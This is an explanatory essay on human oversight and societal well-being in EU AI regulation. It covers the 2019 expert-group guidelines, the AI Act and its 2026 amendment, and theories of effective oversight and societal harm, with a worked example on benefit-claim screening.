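# Human Oversight and Societal Well-being in Assessing AI Systems by Use Case

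## The two requirements and the law that took them up

Human oversight and societal well-being are two of the qualities European policymakers expect of a trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) system. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor a system, override its outputs, stop it, or decide not to use it. Societal well-being concerns a system's effects on society, including those no single user would notice. Both arise whenever assessors examine a particular use of AI, such as screening benefit claims for fraud or ranking job applicants. A common response to worries about such uses is that a person checks the output. Because this check only sometimes prevents harm to society, a useful assessment must establish when it can.

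Both requirements come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019 for the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2024, EU lawmakers passed the binding AI Act, which gives much more legal weight to oversight than to well-being.

### The 2019 guidelines

The European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group had to write ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where robustness covers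 a system's social environment as well as its engineering.

The ethical part starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The group used "explicability" to mean that people should be able to learn how a system works and why it produced a given output. These principles are too broad to check a product against directly, so the group developed seven requirements from them.

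| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, their fundamental rights are safe, and proper oversight mechanisms exist |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, the quality and integrity of data, and legitimate access to it |
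| Transparency | Traceable data and systems, explanations suited to the audience, and notice to people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, and a say for those with a stake in the system |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, future generations included, and attention to the environment and to effects on society |
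| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, auditability, and redress for people whom a system harms |

The group gave all seven equal importance and expected them to support one another, with separate advice for cases in which they conflict.

The requirement for human agency and oversight covers fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. To protect fundamental rights, the group wanted an assessment before development begins wherever a system might infringe them, and a way for outsiders to report problems afterwards. Human agency means that people who use an AI system, or are affected by its results, can make their own informed choices about it. They need to know enough to understand the system and, where possible, challenge it. The group tied this to an existing right in EU data protection law, the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly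 serious effects. The group also named three forms of human oversight.

A benefits office that uses software to flag suspicious claims can illustrate all three. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in each decision. A caseworker reads every flagged file before the office stops a payment. With a *human on the loop*, people intervene in the system's design and then monitor its operation. A supervisor sets the score at which the software flags a claim and checks the error rate each month, without seeing every case. With a *human in command*, managers consider the system's overall activity, including its wider economic and social effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

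The group did not recommend human-in-the-loop oversight everywhere, because it considered intervention in every decision impossible or undesirable in many cases. It wanted more testing and stricter governance wherever people can exercise less oversight. Only its definition of human-in-command mentions effects on society, so the caseworker who reads one file at a time has a narrower job than the manager who can withdraw the software, even though both count as overseers.

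Societal and environmental well-being likewise covers three matters. The first, environmental impact, concerns the energy and other resources used to build and run a system, along with its supply chain. The second is social impact. The group had in mind systems that people treat as social partners at work, at school or in care, and how long exposure to them might affect relationships and mental health. The third, society and democracy, extends the assessment from individuals to institutions, with particular care around elections and political decisions.

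A news app that ranks stories for each reader is an everyday example of that last heading. Readers may like what they get, and any of them can close the app. But if the ranking pushes reports on local elections out of sight across a whole city, it harms the city's public debate, and no single reader can notice this.

The oversight requirement is worded more specifically than the well-being requirement, which makes it easier to apply. The European Commission summarises the group's text on oversight as a demand for "proper oversight mechanisms" and names three approaches. It summarises the text on well-being as saying that social and societal impact "should be carefully considered". An assessor can check whether a stop function exists and who has the authority to use it, but a duty to consider impact carefully provides nothing comparable to check.

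The guidelines came with a trial assessment list, which organisations tested between June and December 2019. The group revised the list based on their comments and published it in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist for AI developers and users. Neither the guidelines nor the checklist had legal force.

### The AI Act

Most regulators who wanted to limit the risks of AI have issued ethics guidelines or recommendations. Smuha (2025) observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules instead. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

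Lawmakers considered the guidelines but went beyond them by making binding rules. In the Act's preamble, they describe the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" alongside those binding rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). They also say that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account (SpringLex's copy of the preamble).

The Act made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems but created no requirement of its own for well-being. Well-being is most clearly reflected in the statement of purpose that opens the Act. The aims listed there include protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. This statement guides how the other articles are read, but a company cannot comply with it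 or breach it as it can a requirement.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk systems, which are lawful but must meet binding requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because the Act's third annex lists its use, as it does for CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. The third level carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or when an image is artificial. All other systems, which the Commission considers to be most AI, fall into the lowest level, for which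 the Act sets no design or oversight requirements.

These levels apply to uses, so the same technology can fall into several of them. Consider a program that scores texts by how closely they resemble a sample. A librarian who uses it to find related articles is at the bottom level. A recruiter who buys it as a tool for ranking applications is dealing with a high-risk system, although the code may be identical. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend not only on the software but also on whom its output affects and what they stand to lose. The Commission gives a similar reason for having rules at all. It is often impossible to find out why a system reached its result, so it is hard to establish whether somebody was treated unfairly in a hiring decision or an application for a public benefit.

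The Act identifies a system's use by its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, in a specific context and under specific conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material are the evidence for this purpose, so a brochure promising faster shortlisting counts. A separate term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, covers uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely, such as a manager using a tool for planning staff training to choose whom to dismiss.

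General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are a large exception to regulation by use. They can perform many distinct tasks and have no single purpose to classify, so lawmakers regulate them by capability. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on these models during negotiations. Of the Act's definitions, the one for "systemic risk", a term reserved for the most capable models, refers most directly to harm to society. It includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". The general definition of risk, which applies to hiring software and benefit screening, mentions harm without specifying to whom.

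Regulation by use serves the well-being requirement poorly when a harm builds up slowly across many harmless-looking uses, because nobody has a reason to class any one of them as high-risk. The news app is an example, since ranking stories is not a listed use unless the provider intends it to sway votes. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. When lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, they made those assessments the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms, and referred to the platforms' potential for "complex and large societal harms". A smaller app would fall outside both laws on this point.

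The Act divides duties among several roles, two of which matter most here. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. When a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a hospital, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A benefits agency that commissions its own fraud-screening software and runs it under its own name is both. As the law firm Freshfields points out, most of the obligations fall on the provider, including risk management and the documentation needed to show compliance. This division affects oversight because the provider designs the means of intervention, while the deployer employs the people who have to intervene and decides how much time they get.

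### Where the law stands in December 2026

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. According to the preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late, member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities, and compliance was more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers maintain that the changes do not lower the level of protection, but people whose applications or claims pass through the listed systems will wait sixteen months longer for it.

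The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union (2026) dates its decision to 29 June. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the regulation 8 July, the day it was signed. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date, which cannot be right because it precedes both decisions.

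The amended timetable, as set out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, runs as follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already applicable |
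| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for labelling synthetic content |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

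If a provider has lawfully put a listed high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Under the preamble to the amendment, once one unit of a given type and model is on the market, the provider may keep selling others without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A CV-ranking product launched in 2026 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for as long as its provider leaves the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits agency's screening software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Private employers with older hiring software face no fixed deadline.

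One duty that already applies concerns overseers at every level of risk. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who operate AI systems had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding to use such systems in an informed way. Since July 2026, the European Union's amended text has required them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level in any individual. An organisation can thus meet the duty by offering training, whether or not its reviewers learn to recognise a bad output.

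The missing standards are a large part of why the requirements were delayed. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. European Parliament Research reports that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was in place.

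That standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the consumer body ANEC's part in the work, lists human oversight among the standard's subjects, along with risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.

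The quality management standard nevertheless has limited bearing on oversight, because it covers procedures inside the provider's organisation. A provider can follow it, with a documented process for designing oversight into its products, and still sell a tool whose errors a tired caseworker will not catch. The standard applies only to providers, so it does not cover the agency or employer where that caseworker works. The remaining standards in the series are in development, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

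## How oversight and social harm are related in theory

Scholars and policymakers have described five ways in which human oversight of AI relates to preventing social harm. Oversight can be a means of preventing harm, or it can be valuable in itself, even where it prevents none. Testing and governance can sometimes replace it. It can also conflict with preventing harm. Finally, it can operate on the wrong scale, so that even a careful reviewer never encounters the harm. One use of AI can involve several of these relations, and each leads to different advice about who should oversee a system and what they need to know.

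### Oversight as a means of preventing harm

People usually want human oversight of a system so that someone will catch what goes wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and identifies four conditions an overseer needs to meet to achieve it.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that staff can disregard its recommendations and report problems to the provider. If the stop button is broken, or nobody in the workplace considers the overseer's objections, the overseer has only what the authors call pseudo-options.

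*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the task.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it, but even a fit and willing person can lose it in a badly designed job. For example, monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders.

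*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A racist who supervises an admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm, by overriding the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On a common philosophical account, causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore describe an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it must be depends on the use case.

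Working conditions affect how well people oversee AI systems. Time pressure limits what an overseer can find out. A personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness has conflicting goals if the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Overseers may be more attentive if they must explain their decisions, but they may stop overriding the system if every override requires a report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, although they can make good intentions more likely by making the job motivating and satisfying.

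Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for a person to reduce harm. The person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors while it runs, or rely on it selectively enough that the two together outperform either alone.

Human oversight may help because people may be better than software at weighing ethical considerations and judging unusual cases. But organisations often buy a system because they expect it to outperform their staff, and then ask the same staff to supervise it. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and experiments have measured how often overseers succeed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but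 unable to do so. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly distinguishes taking part in a decision from overseeing it. Somebody who approves every output without thought is in the loop but is not overseeing the system, while an overseer can intervene without handling every case.

Because the four conditions concern a particular risk, the same person can meet them for one harm and fail them for another. A benefits caseworker who can read a claimant's whole file and restore a payment may be an effective safeguard against wrongly stopping that claimant's money. The same caseworker may lack both the knowledge and the power to address software that flags one part of the population more often than another. An assessor must therefore name the harm before asking whether oversight is effective.

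### Oversight as valuable in itself

Suppose an agency's screening program made fewer wrongful decisions alone than with a human reviewer. If oversight is only a means of preventing harm, the agency should remove the reviewer. Those who would keep the reviewer need another reason, and the main ones are dignity, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions.

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity for genuine human involvement in every consequential decision about a person's rights and well-being, and opposes leaving areas such as credit, health care, employment and criminal justice entirely to automated systems. On such a view, a claimant deserves the judgement of somebody who can understand what losing the payment would mean. It is hard to decide how many extra errors this is worth, because a claimant who cannot pay the rent after a reviewer's mistake has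 little reason to feel respected.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) makes a broader version of the argument, treating oversight as an exercise of human agency. People help shape AI systems through their choices and the data they contribute, as well as by checking outputs. A procedural checklist leaves out this influence, but the broader view gives an assessor little to examine in a given use.

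Accountability requires that somebody can answer for a decision. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. Feelings of responsibility can differ from responsibility itself, but these results fit the philosophical account that Sterz and colleagues draw on. If a caseworker can neither understand nor change a decision, putting their name on it gives the agency someone to blame but does not make the decision accountable. Oversight must therefore meet much the same conditions to provide accountability as to prevent harm.

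Contestability means that people can challenge a decision and get a response. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, examine how companies govern AI and regard public challenge as a guard against erroneous, exclusionary and arbitrary decisions. They argue that it requires people to be able to organise, power to be divided, and the public to have independent sources of information. They stress collective challenge because a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group. Consultations run by a company are a poor substitute if the company decides who takes part and which questions are open.

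A caseworker who reconsiders a file gives one claimant a hearing. To challenge the rule the software uses to select files, claimants would have to find one another and obtain statistics about the system, and individual appeals do not help them do either.

In public administration, these values overlap with societal well-being. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, considers officials who use an AI system to make decisions but lack the knowledge to judge its output. They become less accountable for whether their decisions are lawful. This weakens the rule of law, which also matters to people who have never claimed a benefit. Treating the output as only advice offers little protection, because careful review can look like delay in an office with a large backlog. If officials then review the output only superficially, their review contributes to a harm to society as well as failing to prevent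 it.

### Other safeguards in place of oversight

The 2019 guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance where oversight is limited. They therefore treat oversight as one of several safeguards that can make up for one another's weaknesses. Gaube and colleagues also place oversight within a larger system of risk management, because it cannot address every risk.

Substitution works best when a harm shows up in tests. Before caseworkers start using a benefits screener, its developer can run it on past claims and compare how often it flags different groups. This test can cover far more claims than any caseworker will read.

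Testing can also help decide where people are most needed. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system can proceed alone if the set holds a single answer, while a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, people working with the system made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from that set.

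Tests are less useful for harms that develop after launch. A developer cannot fully test how claimants will behave once they know about the screener, or what will happen if ten other agencies buy it. Managing those harms requires governance, which means someone has to examine data from the system's operation and have the authority to change or withdraw the system.

The guidelines do not specify how much testing makes up for a missing reviewer. Their advice also does not mean that an organisation may test less because it has reviewers. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues fear that organisations will use oversight this way, to legitimise imperfect systems.

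### When autonomy and harm prevention conflict

The expert group accepted that two of its principles, respect for human autonomy and prevention of harm, can conflict. Its example was predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. This may reduce crime, but it can involve surveillance that intrudes on people's liberty and control over their data. Better forecasts would not remove the conflict, because the system relies on surveillance.

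The group set rules for handling such conflicts but offered no fixed solution. An organisation should identify the interests and values at stake, acknowledge the trade-off openly and evaluate the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. It should document its reasons, and the person who decides should remain accountable and keep reviewing the decision. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded against benefits. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation should not develop, deploy or use the system in that form.

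These rules give more guidance on how to decide than on which trade-offs are acceptable. The police force that wants the software may itself judge whether the intrusion is tolerable, and because the guidelines were voluntary, nobody could compel the force to stop.

Applying the ban on unacceptable trade-offs also requires a human in command. An officer who reviews one forecast can ignore it, but has no authority to decide that a city should do without the surveillance that all the forecasts depend on.

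Oversight can also conflict with preventing harm. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override outputs that were accurate or fair. Letting overseers override any output protects their autonomy but exposes other people to these mistakes, while removing that power would leave nobody able to correct the system. An organisation can ease the conflict by checking overrides for errors and bias, just as it checks the system's outputs.

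### Harm that no single decision shows

In each of these relations, the overseer has some chance of noticing the harm. This chance disappears if the harm exists only across many decisions and the overseer examines them one at a time.

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is at stake. Her example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If its use leads to wrongful discrimination against one person, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour the system affects, even if they do not know one another. Everyone, including people the system is never used on, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and a wrongful setback to that interest is *societal harm*.

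She finds the same pattern in two other uses. Targeted political manipulation affects both the voter who receives a message and the integrity of an election in which everyone has a stake. Flawed automated advice to public officials affects both the person whose case they decide and the rule of law.

The law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices. Smuha gives three reasons why they may not do so:

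- The *knowledge gap problem*: people often do not know that a system has harmed them, because they cannot see how it works or even that somebody used it. If they suspect harm, they may be unable to prove it.
- The *threshold problem*: the harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge, even when the harm to society is large.
- The *egocentrism problem*: people may consent to a practice because they gain something from it, although it harms others. Somebody who gives an app personal data in return for a free service may help a political campaign influence other voters.

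The egocentrism problem is a conflict between human agency and societal well-being. Each user makes a choice, perhaps an informed one, but some of the harm falls on people who had no say in it.

Societal harm is even harder to trace because it often appears long after people start using a system and usually results from widespread or repeated use. Responsibility can be hard to assign among the components of a system, among the people in an organisation that uses it, and among the many organisations that use similar systems, because each contributes only a small part of the harm.

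One objection is that societal harm is not a separate kind of harm. A society consists of people, so any damage to it must eventually harm some of them. If the law protected everyone's rights against discrimination, manipulation and unfair procedure, there might be nothing left for a vaguer category to cover. Human rights can also serve large public causes. Smuha herself cites the 2019 *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

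She replies that the interests differ. A person who never goes to court still has an interest in honest courts, which is different from a defendant's interest in a fair trial. Human rights remain essential, and most have a societal side, but enforcing them usually requires proof that a specific person suffered harm. The EU's data protection law lets some organisations complain on people's behalf, and member states may allow this without a mandate from the person affected. Even then, the organisation must show that somebody's rights were infringed.

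The three problems show that individual remedies often fail, but they don't show that societal harm differs in kind from individual harm. A sceptic could accept all three and still regard societal harm as many small individual harms. The courts example better supports a difference in kind, because the interest belongs equally to people whom no flawed decision has affected. The dispute matters less for the design of oversight than it seems, because on either view someone has to look beyond the individual case.

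### A worked example: screening benefit claims

A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates how much difference the scale of review can make. The agency has 100,000 claimants in two groups of 50,000. Its software flags 3,000 claimants (6%) in the first group and 2,000 (4%) in the second for possible fraud. The agency divides the 5,000 flagged files at random among 100 caseworkers, who read 50 each.

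A caseworker can expect about 30 files from the first group and 20 from the second. Whether that split is suspicious depends on how often chance would produce it if the software flagged both groups equally. In that case, the number from the first group among *n* files would average *n*/2, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation around the average) of √*n*/2. For 50 files, the average is 25 and the standard deviation about 3.5, so a count of 30 is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce 30 or more files from the first group about one time in ten.

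By chance alone, the count for all 5,000 files would average 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 35. The actual count of 3,000 is 500 higher, or about 14 standard deviations, so chance is a very implausible explanation. The proportions are the same as in the caseworker's pile, but with 100 times as many files, the gap is 100 times larger while the standard deviation is only ten times larger. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is therefore ten times larger.

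Individual caseworkers would see different patterns. Because the files are distributed at random, about ten of the 100 caseworkers would receive at least as many files from the second group as from the first. Caseworkers also do not see the claims that the software did not flag. A 30 to 20 split suggests unequal treatment only to someone who knows that the two groups are the same size. If the first group made up 60% of all claimants, equal flagging would produce the same split.

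Reviewing the files more accurately would not solve the problem. Suppose four in five flags are wrong in both groups and the caseworkers catch every error. Their review prevents the individual harm of wrongly stopped payments, but the collective harm of unequal suspicion remains because the agency has still investigated 2,400 blameless people in the first group and 1,600 in the second.

A human-on-the-loop supervisor could detect this harm if they knew what share of each group the software flags. A monthly error rate would not be enough, because 80% of the flags are wrong in each group. The agency can calculate the share flagged in each group only if it has lawful access to data on who belongs to which group. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which can monitor fairness between groups over days or weeks.

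| Overseer | What they can see | What they can change | Harm they can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker (in the loop) | About 50 flagged files | The outcome of each file | Individual: a wrongly stopped payment |
| Supervisor (on the loop) | All flags, with rates by group if the agency has the data | The score that triggers a flag, or the software's design | Collective: a heavier burden on one group |
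| Head of the agency (in command) | The supervisor's findings, complaints and the agency's wider aims | Whether the agency uses the software | Societal, in part: the agency's unequal treatment of citizens |

The difference between 6% and 4% does not by itself prove that the software is unfair, because one group might have more irregular incomes and therefore more real discrepancies in its claims. To find out, the supervisor could compare how often flags prove correct in each group and have staff check a random sample of unflagged claims.

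*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a similar uncertainty in hiring. In its example, an AI system selects four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as a sign of unfairness under the provider's standard. The overseer or a superior may still have the final say on whether the result is unfair, and it is unclear whether the provider's standard binds them. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would close the gap. Aggregate figures can help an overseer find differences between groups, but someone must still decide which differences are acceptable.

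### Harm that builds up across lawful systems

The head of a benefits agency can stop only that agency's use of the software, but some harms arise across several organisations, none of which has broken the law. In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, Heidi Lund argues that EU rules are largely designed to address identifiable harm to individuals, technical risks and illegal content, and therefore miss the combined effects of lawful systems.

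Lund separates the mechanism from the outcome. The mechanism works on individual users, for example when an app recommends whatever keeps them engaged. The outcome is a change across the population after millions of people have used such systems repeatedly. She distinguishes three types of risk:

- *Informational risks* affect the quality of the information available to the public, as when systems spread misleading content on a large scale.
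- *Cognitive risks* affect how people interpret information over the long term, as when extreme claims gradually come to seem normal.
- *Behavioural risks* affect what people choose and do, as when a design encourages dependence or captures their attention.

In one of her examples, someone pauses on a dieting video, and the recommender system treats the pause as a sign of interest. It then shows more videos about weight loss, some of them more extreme, while medical advice and videos about recovery appear less often. The risk comes from what the person sees over weeks and from how many people have the same experience, so it can exist even if no single video is illegal or obviously harmful.

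A regulator who investigates case by case has trouble with this kind of harm, because there may be no illegal act to find, no single company to hold responsible and no clear chain of causes. Human review of the videos would have the same weakness as the caseworker's review of files, because a moderator who approved each video correctly would never see the sequence. The company could study the sequences its own users watch, but not those on a competitor's app.

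The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the size of the harm. Lund argues that large field experiments have shown that algorithmic systems affect offline behaviour, and cites one on social influence and political mobilisation that involved 61 million people. That study supports her claims about shopping or trade only indirectly. She acknowledges that researchers still dispute how large and harmful filter bubbles are, where people mostly see information that matches their existing views, and that there is little systematic measurement of effects on trade. Her analysis gives good reason to monitor such effects, but it does not establish how much damage they have done.

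Lund wants authorities to recognise these risks explicitly and make fuller use of existing laws, with better access to data and stronger enforcement. She does not propose new legislation. Smuha had criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act on related grounds, arguing that it assessed the risk of each system in isolation without considering the cumulative or long-term effects of widespread use.

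### Remedies from environmental law

Smuha looks for solutions in environmental law, which has long dealt with the same kind of problem. A single factory's emissions may do little harm, the damage may appear years later, and it may affect people in another country who do not know its source. Lawmakers therefore stopped relying only on victims who could prove an injury. Smuha identifies three kinds of measures they introduced and adapts each to AI.

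The first is public oversight. EU law requires an environmental impact assessment, in which the public can take part, before projects likely to have significant effects go ahead. Smuha proposes that a public administration assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it. The administration would publish the assessment and invite comments. Once the system was in use, the administration would evaluate it regularly and allow independent audits. In the benefits example, claimants' organisations could ask before launch how often the software would flag each group.

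Smuha's second measure is public monitoring. She suggests that a new or existing body gather independent information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the state of the environment. Such a body could notice a pattern across many agencies or companies that none of them could see alone.

The third is a set of procedural rights that people can use without proving they were harmed. In environmental matters, these include rights to obtain information from public authorities, comment on their decisions and challenge those decisions in court. For AI, they would let a researcher or civil society group obtain information about a public system and challenge an authority that had failed to assess it properly. This would address all three of Smuha's problems with individual remedies: outsiders could find information that victims lack, no one would need to show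 a large personal loss, and one person's consent would not prevent others from acting.

Smuha presents environmental law as an imperfect model, since its procedural rights have had gaps. In 2017, a United Nations committee concluded that the EU had not fully met its obligations on access to justice. Harm from AI is also often harder to measure than pollution. An inspector can measure an oil spill but has no comparable instrument for the rule of law. Smuha suggests dividing such interests into more concrete elements, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. For a benefits agency, these might include whether claimants receive reasons for decisions, how long appeals take and how often courts overturn the results. A monitoring body could track these over time, though it would still have to work out how much of any change was due to the software.

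## How the AI Act sorts uses, and why adding a human reviewer rarely changes the result

Under the AI Act, a provider has to classify its system before selling it or putting it into service, and the classification determines whether the Act requires human oversight. The provider checks whether the Act prohibits the use, whether the system belongs to a regulated product that needs outside certification, and whether the use appears in the Act's third annex. A use in the annex makes the system high-risk unless an exception known as the *filter* applies. At most of these steps, having a person check the output doesn't change the result.

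The European Commission published the most detailed guide to the process, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for comment on 19 May. It had been due on 2 February, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

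The Commission does not appear to have published that version by early December 2026. It planned to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before adopting it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Board's 18 November meeting without mentioning the guidelines. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is the best available evidence of how the Commission reads the law, though details may change.

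### Prohibited practices

Article 5 contains the nine prohibited practices. Besides social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and school, the European Commission lists:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- using biometric data to deduce protected characteristics
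- real-time biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

Human judgement affects the scope of two of these bans. The ban on crime prediction covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, but not systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban on police use of real-time biometric identification has exceptions for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, but a court or independent authority must normally authorise the use first. Police also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. In both cases, a person must do more than approve an output, either by providing independent evidence of a crime or by deciding whether the police should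 use the system at all.

The last ban on the list, added by the 2026 amendment, prohibits providers from supplying a system intended to generate such material. It also prohibits supplying one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to generate the material. Whether an ordinary image generator is lawful can therefore depend on its safeguards. Safeguards do not have this effect on uses in the third annex, where a system starts in the same class however well it is supervised.

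A system that falls outside a prohibition is often still high-risk. The ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, has an exception for medical and safety reasons. A system used under this exception is lawful but will normally be high-risk, because Annex III also lists emotion recognition.

### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) deals with products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks whether it meets the legal requirements.

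The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. For example, a lift manufacturer might add software that predicts where passengers will be waiting and sends empty cars there. The software is a safety component if an error could make a car move with its doors open, but not if an error would only make people wait longer.

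The amendment also excludes products that need outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. It moves machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own sectoral law. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

Neither condition depends on whether a person supervises the system, and neither covers harm to society unless it involves injury or damage to property. A care robot that never hurts anyone but leaves its users more isolated would raise the social concerns in the 2019 guidelines, but the isolation would not make it high-risk.

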